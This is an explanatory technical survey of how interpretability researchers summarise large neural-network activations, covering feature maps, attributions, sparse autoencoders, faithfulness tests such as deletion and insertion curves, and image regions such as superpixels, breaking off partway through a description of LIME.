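# Methods for summarising large feature maps and activations in neural network interpretability

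## What feature maps are and why they are too large to read

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting millions or billions of internal constants, called weights, until the outputs are right. Interpretability is the study of how a trained network gets from input to output. Researchers examine the intermediate numbers that the network computes along the way, but there are far too many to read. Summarisation methods replace these numbers with something a person can understand, such as a heatmap, a ranked list or a small diagram.

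### Layers, activations and channels

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the previous stage and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The results are the layer's activations, and the slot that holds each one is a neuron.

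Convolutional networks, for many years the standard design for images, run the same detectors at every position in the image. One detector may respond to edges, another to fur. Each detector is a channel, and a layer's output is a three-dimensional block (height, width and channels) called its feature map. Some textbooks use that name for the grid of a single channel, but summarising a layer means dealing with the whole block.

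A much-studied example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category. In between, the grid shrinks from 112 by 112 positions near the input to 7 by 7 near the end, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 1,024.

The raw scores at the end of the network are called logits. A final softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Interpretability researchers often try to explain a single logit, such as why "Labrador retriever" scored so high. One tool for this is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when one activation rises slightly and the rest of its layer stays fixed. A single backward pass through the network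 computes the gradient for every activation in a layer, so the gradients fill a block of the same shape as the activations.

### Text and image patches

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the usual arrangement, the transformer. The model looks up a vector (an ordered list of *d* numbers) for each of the *n* tokens and stacks these vectors into a table of *n* rows and *d* columns. Each layer keeps that shape and adds two updates to every row. An attention block brings in information from the same position and earlier ones; a feed-forward block then works on each row separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector *h* at one position after layer ℓ is

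*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward).

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns a position's vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax of these logits is the model's prediction of the next token.

A language model's feature map is a two-dimensional array, with positions along one axis and channels along the other. Calling the columns "channels" can mislead, because a single column of the residual stream need not mean anything. Ferrando and colleagues explain why using a network that computes *xW*₁*W*₂, two matrix multiplications with nothing in between. Inserting a rotation *O* and its inverse, to give *xW*₁*OO*⁻¹*W*₂, changes the intermediate numbers but not the output. A function such as ReLU, which acts on each number separately, prevents this and makes it more likely that individual numbers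 have a meaning of their own. GoogLeNet applies ReLU after all its convolutions. In a transformer, such a function sits inside the feed-forward blocks, and Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for its outputs.

Vision transformers apply the same design to images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of *H* by *W* pixels into square patches of side *P*, which gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches, and treated each patch like a token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 gives 196 patches. The width stays constant through all layers (768 numbers per patch in the smallest of their three models, 1,280 in the largest). They also put an extra vector, the class token, in front of the sequence, and the classifier takes its input from that vector alone. The 196 patches fit in a 14-by-14 grid, but the class token has no place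 in that grid, so a heatmap of the patches leaves it out.

### How many numbers there are

One Inception module in the middle of GoogLeNet, labelled "inception (4d)" in the original paper, outputs 14 by 14 positions with 528 channels each, or 103,488 activations for one image. Reading one activation per second without a break would take almost 29 hours. The network's nine Inception modules together produce about 1.24 million activations per image.

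The layer's activations are hard to read because there are so many of them and because they have no obvious meaning or way to be displayed. The input image holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, more than the layer does, but a person can take it in at a glance because pixel values have an obvious meaning and are easy to display. To make activations easier to interpret, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues paired each neuron with a synthetic picture of what makes it respond in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). These pictures give the activations a meaning but don't reduce their number.

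Language models are orders of magnitude larger. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model from 2026, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and Qwen gives its context length as 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000. For a million tokens, one layer's residual stream contains about 4.1 billion numbers, which would take about 130 years to read at one per second. The 32 layers together contain about 131 billion. Inputs of this length are no longer unusual. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million-token context window for all four of the latest Claude models.

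Attention adds more data to read. For each position in a text, every attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention block) assigns a weight to each earlier position, which comes to about five billion weights per head for 100,000 tokens. Beyond this length, traditional analysis of attention needs terabytes of memory, according to *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025). *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that most researchers have stayed with short texts, and calls the range of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge for the field.

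Studying a network's general behaviour requires activations from many inputs, which adds to the amount of data. For images, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) describes a four-dimensional array of images × height × width × channels. For text, *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that a token takes 2 bytes to store, while its activations at one place in the model take about 8,000 bytes. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens, and about 17 pebibytes (some 17,000 tebibytes) for all sites and layers of that model and a smaller one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing roughly 110 petabytes of data. Activations at this scale are difficult even for a computer to store, and there are too many for a person to read.

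### Three ways to slice the block

Olah and colleagues describe the feature map of an image network as a cube that can be cut along its axes. For the GoogLeNet layer above, cutting by position gives 196 vectors of 528 numbers, each containing every detector's response at one position. Cutting by channel gives 528 grids of 196 numbers, each showing where one detector responded. Cutting by both position and channel gives 103,488 individual neurons.

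Slicing activations by position or by channel gives a readable summary only if each slice is reduced to one value, and Olah and colleagues call both kinds of aggregation "extremely lossy". A score per position shows where something important was, but not which detector found it. A score per channel shows that the floppy-ear detector mattered for "Labrador retriever", but not whether it responded to the dog's ear or to a cushion. Single neurons preserve both kinds of information, but there are tens of thousands of them, too many for any display, and even the hundreds of channels can overwhelm a reader.

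Showing both summaries side by side does not tell the reader which feature was detected at which position. Suppose there are two positions, left and right, and two detectors, ear and snout. In one image, the ear detector has activation 1 on the left and the snout detector has activation 1 on the right. In another image, they are the other way round. Each position and each detector sums to 1 in both images, so the summaries are identical even though the ear and snout have swapped places. For the GoogLeNet layer, the position and channel totals come to 724 numbers, which are too few to determine the layer's 103,488 activations.

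Summarising a feature map necessarily loses information. How badly this misleads people is less certain, because Olah and colleagues argue from demonstrations and call their own interfaces speculative. They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, yet they still found neurons that respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. A list of every neuron's activation is too long to read, and the entries for these neurons are also hard to interpret individually. Olah and colleagues therefore used matrix factorisation to build groups that combine channels with positions, instead of dividing the activations by neuron, channel or position.

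### Partition, aggregate, select

Most summaries of activations are built from three operations. Partition sorts the numbers into groups. Aggregation computes one value per group, such as the mean, maximum or sum. Selection keeps only a few of the results. A simple summary of the GoogLeNet layer might group the activations by channel, average each channel over its 196 positions and list the ten highest averages, which reduces 103,488 numbers to 528 and then to 10. The *activation atlas* article compares the task of organising millions of activations to a histogram, which uses only partition and aggregation, since it sorts numbers into bins and counts them.

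The groups need not be neat boxes. In matrix factorisation a neuron can belong partly to several groups, and a method may also select before it aggregates. It still helps to take the operations apart, because each one loses something different:

- Partition fixes which distinctions can survive at all. Nothing done later can separate the left ear from the right one if both fell into the same group.
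- Aggregation hides variation within a group. A channel with one activation of 196 and a channel with 196 activations of 1 have the same mean.
- Selection drops the tail, and the tail can be heavy. If ten channels each add 1 to a logit and the other 518 each add 0.05, the ten on the list account for 10 and the unlisted ones for almost 26.

Selecting activations also requires a measure that is comparable across the model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the project that stored 110 petabytes, that the raw size of activation vectors can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. Ranking raw values across a whole model would therefore mostly pick out the layers with large values.

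### Activations, gradients and attributions

The same operations apply to three different blocks of numbers, and a reader who mistakes one for another will draw the wrong conclusion from a perfectly good summary. Activations show what the network detected. Gradients show what would change the output. Attributions are scores for how much each part contributed to the output that the network actually gave. Olah and colleagues compute them by a linear approximation:

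attribution = activation × gradient.

Consider three invented neurons in a network that has just classified a photograph of a Labrador on a lawn.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient of the "Labrador" logit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Grass | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog snout | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ranking by activation puts grass first, although grass has no effect on this logit. Ranking by gradient puts the snout first because, although no snout is visible in this picture, a visible one would raise the score fastest. Ranking by attribution puts the ear first. None of the three rankings is wrong, but a caption is nearly useless if it doesn't specify which one is shown.

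Attributions are convenient to summarise because a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. But gradients and attributions, unlike activations after a ReLU, can be negative, so strong effects with opposite signs may cancel out in a sum or mean. Some methods avoid this by discarding the sign. In text, for example, researchers often take the length of the gradient with respect to each token's vector, which gives one non-negative number per token.

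Attributions are the least well founded of the three. The product formula is a linear approximation around the current input, and it can fail badly where the output has levelled off. For example, if an output rises with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 3 is zero. The attribution is therefore also zero, even though the output would vanish without that activation. An alternative is to remove part of the input and measure the change in the output directly, but this has its own difficulties. Olah and colleagues concede that no attribution method is clearly right, and they trust attribution more between neighbouring layers, where the relation is close to linear, than across the full depth of a network.

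### Detail, faithfulness and readability

A good summary is detailed, faithful and readable. Detail is how finely it separates places, detectors and inputs. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the network computes. One test is to remove the parts that rank highest and see how the output changes. Readability is whether a person can understand the summary, which for Olah and colleagues includes not being misled by it. The full feature map has all the detail and is faithful by definition, but it is too large for anyone to read. A ten-line list is easy to read but may omit most of what produced the output.

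A summary can discard detail and still be faithful if the rest of the network doesn't use that detail. Near its end, GoogLeNet averages each of its 1,024 channels over the 49 remaining positions and passes only the averages to the classifier, so a summary that takes the same averages there loses nothing the classifier uses. Averaging at the 14-by-14 layer removes information about how parts are arranged, which later layers still use.

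McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and varied the target number of active directions between 10 and 150 per token. With more active directions, the autoencoders reproduced the activations more accurately, and the individual directions stayed about as easy to interpret, according to an automated score. The main drawback was a longer list to read, with up to 150 directions for a single token in a text that may contain a million tokens.

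## What makes a summary of activations faithful, and how this is tested

A summary of activations can be faithful in two senses. It can hold enough information to rebuild the original activations closely, and the rest of the network can behave the same way when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. A summary can meet the first standard and fail the second, because a small error in the activations can cause a large change in the output.

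### Small errors with large effects

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (10, 0.1), and the rest of the network assigns probabilities to two classes, A and B. The logit for A is 50 times the second activation, and the logit for B is fixed at 0. The logit for A is therefore 5, so the softmax gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.993.

A summary that keeps only the larger activation turns the vector into (10, 0). This changes the vector by 0.1, or 1% of its length, but the logit falls to 0 and the probability to 0.5. A summary that keeps only the smaller activation turns the vector into (0, 0.1). This removes almost all of the original vector but doesn't change the output.

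An error in the summarised activations generally changes the output by roughly the error multiplied by the gradient, so even a small error can have a large effect where the gradient is steep. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in an image classifier. They chose images that the classifier labelled correctly, then replaced the activations near the end of the network with reconstructions from CRAFT, a matrix factorisation method. Accuracy on images of trains fell from 100% to 40%, but stayed at 100% when the factorisation included a penalty for changed predictions.

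In language models, too, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions changed the model's predictions significantly more than random points at the same distance from the original activation. Part of this gap came from how the random points were chosen. When their directions varied in the way real activations do, their effects were closer to those of the SAE reconstructions, though this depended on the layer.

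Which sense of faithfulness matters depends on the question. A researcher asking why the network gave this output needs the second activation in the example. If the question is what the layer detected, the summary should include the 10, which may matter for another input.

### Reconstruction error

The simplest test compares each original vector *x* with its rebuilt version *x̂*. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses two common forms:

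normalised error = mean of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / ‖*x*‖²

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x̄* is the average activation vector over the data. If all the vectors share a large constant part, a summary that returns only this constant will have a small normalised error but explain none of the variance. Squaring also makes errors look smaller, so the 1% change in the example is a normalised error of only 0.01%.

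The test requires a way to reconstruct the activations from the summary, which a heatmap or a top-ten list does not provide. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* (2026) provides one for summaries in ordinary English. One language model describes an activation in words, a second reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The paper explains that researchers cannot check the description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

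A good reconstruction is weak evidence that the summary has found the right parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE they trained explained 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, almost all of them frequent ones. Explaining 71% of the variance therefore does not mean that an SAE has found 71% of the directions, though results from artificial data cannot establish how many it misses in a real model.

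### Running the network on the rebuilt activations

To test the second sense of faithfulness, researchers stop the network at one layer, swap in the rebuilt activations and let it finish. For a language model they then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, turn the result into a score called loss recovered:

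loss recovered = (*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H*orig − *H*₀)

*H*orig is the loss of the original model, *H*\* is the loss with the reconstructed activations, and *H*₀ is the loss when the activations are replaced with zeros. A score of 1 means that using the reconstructed activations does not raise the loss. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.3 and 12, the score is (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2.0) = 0.97.

This score depends heavily on how much damage the zeros do. *SharedSAE* replaces the activations with their average instead of zeros, which usually does less damage. If the loss with the average were 7, the same reconstruction would score 4.7/5 = 0.94. Neither score shows how much an extra 0.3 of loss matters. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a more tangible measure by Gao and colleagues, who found that reconstruction errors could make a model perform only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing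 power. *SharedSAE* also reports the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens differ before and after the swap, so it detects changes that leave the loss the same.

A replacement can match the original's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. This matters most for transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input and so replace the layer's computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a layer that computes absolute values, which two ReLUs can do exactly: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature specific to that point, which the original layer did not have. Penalising differences between the transcoder's gradients and the layer's removed the feature, though Olah presents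 these results as preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in another toy model, where transcoders that span several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same result.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Heatmaps and ranked lists do not rebuild the activations, so researchers test the ranking instead. A deletion test on an image has four steps:

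1. Rank the pixels, patches or regions by their scores in the summary.
2. Replace the top-ranked part with a filler, such as black, and run the network.
3. Continue down the ranking until only filler is left, and record the probability of the original class each time.
4. Average the recorded probabilities to get the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a low area under the curve is good because it means the probability fell early. Suppose an image has four patches and the network starts at a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches in the order of one ranking gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.175. The reverse order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, an average of 0.625. The insertion test starts from an image of pure filler and restores the top-ranked parts first, so a high area is good. According to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026),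 the usual filler is zero for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

The procedure also works inside the network. Bhusal and colleagues removed groups of activations from a layer, the most important first, and tracked the classifier's accuracy. Both versions of the test use only the ranking of the parts, so a summary with scores of 100 and 1 for two patches does exactly as well as one with scores of 2 and 1.

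### Agreement between repeated runs

Many methods involve chance. LIME, for example, hides random sets of regions in an image and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses, so two runs on the same image can produce different scores. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measure agreement by running LIME *R* times and averaging the Spearman rank correlation ρ over all pairs of runs:

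consistency = 2/(*R*(*R* − 1)) × Σ ρ(run *a*, run *b*)

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

Researchers train several copies of an SAE from different random starting points and count how many dictionary features (the learned directions) recur. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 SAEs of about 16,000 features trained on the much smaller GPT-2. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. Masking the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than masking four times as many unstable ones.

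Agreement between repeated runs measures stability, and a stable summary can still be wrong. A heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image agrees perfectly across runs but does not depend on the network. One check, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits to Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it does not explain the network. In a less extreme case, Telnoff and colleagues divided scanned pages into text boxes and one large region for everything else. Repeated runs agreed well (0.875), but the insertion score was only 0.179, compared with 0.764 for the text boxes alone.

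A faithful summary can also be unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features, taken together, covered much the same part of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that space along different axes. The individual features in such a list are therefore partly arbitrary, even where the list as a whole describes the activations well.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

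Attribution scores imply predictions: if a part has a high score, changing it should change the output by a corresponding amount. The infidelity measure, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, compares the predicted change with the actual one. For an input *x*, a network *f*, a vector of scores φ and a random change *I*,

infidelity = average of (*I*·φ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))².

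In the example with activations (10, 0.1), the gradient of the logit is (0, 50). The predicted fall in the logit from removing the second activation is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which matches the actual fall. The same method fails for the probability because the probability has nearly levelled off. Its gradient is 0.33, so the predicted fall is 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.03, but the actual fall is 0.49.

The result depends on which changes the researcher tries. Making small random changes to every number tests how noise affects the scores, while setting a few numbers to zero tests what happens when something is missing. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

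Researchers can make more specific predictions about features inside a language model. Karvonen and colleagues include the RAVEL test in *SAEBench*, which involves copying some SAE features from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". If the features separate country from language, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how well the test changes the intended attribute and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

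Passing a test of this sort is weaker evidence than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values, and these scored 0.73 on such edits, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited several of the tests. Two of them switch off features linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations. With 500 features switched off, the scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

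### Plausibility and readability

Plausibility is how convincing a summary seems to a person, which can differ from how faithful it is. In an example from Bhusal and colleagues, CRAFT ranked the head as the most important concept for a classifier's rabbit images, as most people would expect. Their own method ranked the fur on the body first, and its concepts did better on deletion and insertion tests. A faithful summary can also look wrong. Telnoff and colleagues found that a document classifier relied partly on identification codes printed on the pages. A heatmap that highlights a code instead of the contents of an invoice seems mistaken, but it shows a real fault in the classifier.

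Readability is easier to measure than plausibility. The most basic measure is the number of items shown, such as the number of SAE features active per token. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this measure is easy to game, because an SAE with infinitely many features could in theory describe every activation perfectly with a single feature, and the description would be useless.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, measures how much a few items dominate. For *n* importance scores with mean *m*, it is the sum of |*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ| over all ordered pairs, divided by 2*n*²*m*. Four equal scores give 0, scores of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.45, and a single non-zero score among four gives 0.75. Bhusal and colleagues treat a higher value as a simpler explanation, but the index doesn't measure whether the dominant item means anything to a reader.

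*SAEBench* scores labels automatically. A language model looks at texts that activate a feature, writes a description, and then uses it to predict which texts in a new set will activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Chanin repeated this five times on one SAE and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so differences below about 0.016 between single runs mean little. A high score shows that the label fits the feature's activations, but not that the feature matters to the network. The partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.87 on this test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

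Experiments with people test readability and faithfulness together. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a design in which people read an explanation and try to predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adds a control by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation, on inputs similar to the original. People may predict poorly because the explanation is wrong or because they could not follow it, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

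### Masked inputs that the network never normally sees

Most of these tests give the network out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs it would not receive in ordinary use, such as a photograph full of black squares. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing information or just the strangeness of the picture. This is the main objection to deletion and insertion tests, and recent evidence has strengthened it.

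In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the deletion rankings changed with the filler. They show that the same happens even for a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value, so methods that multiply the gradient by the input come out best. The average effect of adding random noise instead depends only on the weight, which favours methods that use the gradient alone. Neither filler is more correct, and a researcher could choose one to suit a favourite method.

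Insertion rankings changed less, but this stability was due to a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, so the score depended mostly on how soon the picture looked normal again. Picard and colleagues also found that fillers that removed more information made the images less normal. They generated a filler that produces zero activations in the network's second-to-last layer, which reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

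Misleading maps can also score well. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution method that beat leading methods on existing measures. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion score directly. On the VGG16 classifier, their maps scored 0.729, compared with 0.453 for Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method. But the maps were fragmented, and applying the same optimisation to an all-black image produced the requested class in 93–100% of cases, depending on the network.

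Zhang and McMillan switched off the channels that had supported the original prediction and reran the insertion test to see what had gone wrong. The optimised maps kept about 80% of their score, while the other methods they list kept 36–46%. The optimised maps therefore got their score largely through channels the network had not relied on for the original image. Switching off channels is itself unnatural, as Zhang and McMillan acknowledge, so the percentages are better for comparing methods than for showing that any one of them is faithful.

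Møller and colleagues defend optimising the curves. They train a separate network to produce the rankings, and report that its maps also do well on other measures, including stability under small changes to the input and the check with random weights. None of these measures tests which internal channels produce the result, so the two findings are compatible. A poor score seems to be stronger evidence against a map than a good score is in its favour. Reporting both insertion and deletion scores also helps. Zhang and McMillan's optimised maps, for example, had the best insertion scores but nearly always the worst deletion scores.

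### Replaced activations and hidden pathways

The same objection applies to replaced activations. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily an intervention can move activations outside their natural range. If natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, 1.41*r* from its centre. The paper also reports such divergence in practice for three common methods, including SAE reconstructions.

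Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, adding any vector *v* with *Wv* = 0 does not change the result. In the two-neuron example, the first activation could take any value without changing the logit.

More seriously, an intervention can change a model's decision through a unit that natural inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit that adds up three hidden units and chooses class A if the total is positive. Natural examples of class A give 0.25 or 0.5 through the first two units, and examples of class B give 0. The third unit is inactive for all of them. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of class B raises the total to 0.5 and flips the decision to A, but the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit. The flip is therefore not good evidence that this direction carries the class. Moving the altered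 activation back into the natural range of class A deactivates the third unit, and the decision no longer flips.

Their remedy is to train interventions to stay close to natural activations. For each altered activation *ĥ* they take *h*\*, the average of natural activations that already have the intended properties, and add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = ½‖*ĥ* − *h*\*‖² − ½cos(*ĥ*, *h*\*)

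In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task, a modified version of the penalty, used on its own, cut the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions worked better on classes outside the training set.

The remedy suits interventions that researchers learn by training, and it needs examples with known properties to average over. It does not directly help with a heatmap or an already trained SAE. Grant and colleagues also warn that staying closer to natural activations reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence. They advise researchers to report how far their interventions diverge and to repeat them in different contexts, since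 a change with no visible effect in one context can alter the output in another.

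## Dividing the input into patches, superpixels and other regions

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, far too many for a readable list of which ones mattered. Researchers can divide the image into a few dozen regions and give each region one score. They can compute a value for every position, such as an activation or an attribution, and then sum or average the values inside each region. They can also hide whole regions and measure how the output changes, which requires no access to the inside of the network.

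### Why single pixels and tokens make poor units

Hiding one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network, and most would hardly change the output because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, trained image classifiers on photographs with an evenly spaced pattern of pixels blacked out. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, hiding 80% of the pixels lowered accuracy only from 95.8% to 94.6%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, hiding half the pixels lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%.

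Such a pattern doesn't show which parts of a picture matter, but it looks like an excellent explanation if the aim is to keep as few pixels as possible without changing the prediction. The classifiers in this experiment were trained on masked images, so an ordinary classifier would probably perform worse on them. The result still shows that the number of hidden pixels is a poor measure of how much information is missing.

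Single tokens have similar problems. In "the plot was not very good", the judgement depends on "not" and "good" together, so a score for either word alone is hard to interpret. Models also split rare words into several tokens that mean little by themselves. If a name occurs ten times in a text, hiding one occurrence may not change the model's answer, even if the answer depends on the name.

### Patches and superpixels

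The simplest regions are fixed patches, the squares of a regular grid. They are quick to compute, have the same size and position in every image, and can match the patches that a vision transformer uses as tokens. Their borders don't depend on the image's content, so one patch may contain half a dog's ear and a piece of the sofa behind it.

Superpixels follow the content more closely. The most common method is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), which Achanta and colleagues published in 2012. It groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour:

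1. Choose the number of superpixels *K* and place *K* centres on a regular grid. For an image of *N* pixels, the spacing is *S* = √(*N*/*K*), so 49 superpixels in an image of 224 by 224 start 32 pixels apart.
2. Compare each centre with the pixels in a window of 2*S* by 2*S* around it, and assign each pixel to the centre with the smallest distance *D*.
3. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
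4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually about ten times.
5. Join small stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

The distance combines the difference in colour with the difference in position:

*D* = √(*d*colour² + *m*²(*d*position/*S*)²)

The constant *m* sets how compact the superpixels are. Suppose a pixel lies 20 pixels from a centre of almost the same colour (colour distance 5) and 12 pixels from a centre of another colour (colour distance 30). With *S* = 32 and *m* = 20, the combined distances are 13.5 and 30.9, so the pixel joins the centre that matches its colour. With *m* = 100, they are 62.7 and 48.0, so the pixel joins the nearer centre. A high *m* therefore gives almost square regions, while a low *m* gives ragged ones that follow edges.

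Other methods also use colour and position but group pixels differently. Quickshift links each pixel to a nearby pixel in a denser part of the space of colours and positions, so the user does not set the number of regions directly. Watershed treats strong edges as ridges in a landscape and floods the landscape from a set of starting points until the pools meet.

### Objects, anatomical areas and sentences

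Superpixels rarely cover a whole object. Segment Anything, a model released by Kirillov and colleagues in 2023, outlines objects and their parts, even in kinds of images it was not trained on. A single score for a dog is easier to interpret than separate scores for nine patches of its fur. But the segments can overlap, their number varies from image to image, and some are very large.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared superpixels with object segments from Segment Anything, using LiMA, a search method that ranks regions by importance. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, 49 superpixels per image did better than object segments on both tests. The insertion score, measured by restoring the top-ranked regions first, was 0.744 for superpixels and 0.715 for object segments (higher is better). The deletion score, measured by removing those regions first, was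 0.093 and 0.191 (lower is better). Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to oversized segments that mix helpful and harmful content. On images that CLIP had misclassified, however, object segments were better for finding a small area that supports the correct class. With at most a quarter of the image visible, CLIP's confidence in that class reached 0.644 on average with object segments and 0.568 with superpixels.

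Medical images can also be divided using an anatomical atlas, a map that splits a standard body part, such as the brain, into named areas. This is possible because the same organs appear in every patient. Software first warps a scan to fit the atlas, and the researcher then averages the attributions within each area. A common brain template has 182 × 218 × 182 points, or about 7.2 million, which an atlas may reduce to around a hundred named areas. Researchers can use these named areas to compare patients, which they cannot do with superpixels. However, the warping may be inaccurate, a tumour may cross the borders between areas, and a small lesion in a large area can disappear in the average.

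In text, the usual larger unit is the sentence. Removing a whole sentence leaves the rest grammatical and keeps phrases such as "not good" intact. But a long sentence may contain both the decisive fact and several irrelevant ones. Long texts also still have many sentences to score, about 5,000 in a text of 100,000 tokens at 20 tokens per sentence. A researcher can score chapters or paragraphs first and then divide only the important ones, though this can miss evidence spread thinly over many paragraphs.

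### Scoring regions with occlusion and LIME

Sliding occlusion is the most direct way to score regions. It moves a grey or black square across the image and records how much the output drops at each position. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 × 13 = 169 positions in a 224 × 224 image. Where the squares overlap, the researcher averages the drops. The result is easy to understand, but each run hides only one place, so the method misses evidence that is duplicated elsewhere in the image.

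LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides several regions at once. In the form that Telnoff and colleagues set out, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into *d* regions and describe each masked version by a binary vector *z*, with 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one. With four regions, (1, 0, 1, 1) hides the second.
2. Draw *N* random vectors, paint the hidden regions in a fixed colour, and record the probability *p* that the network gives to the class in question.
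3. Give each masked image a weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*/σ²), where *D* is the distance between *z* and the vector of all ones. With σ = 1 and ordinary Euclidean distance, an image with one hidden region has *D* = 1 and weight 0.37, while an image with four has *D* = 2 and weight 0.14.
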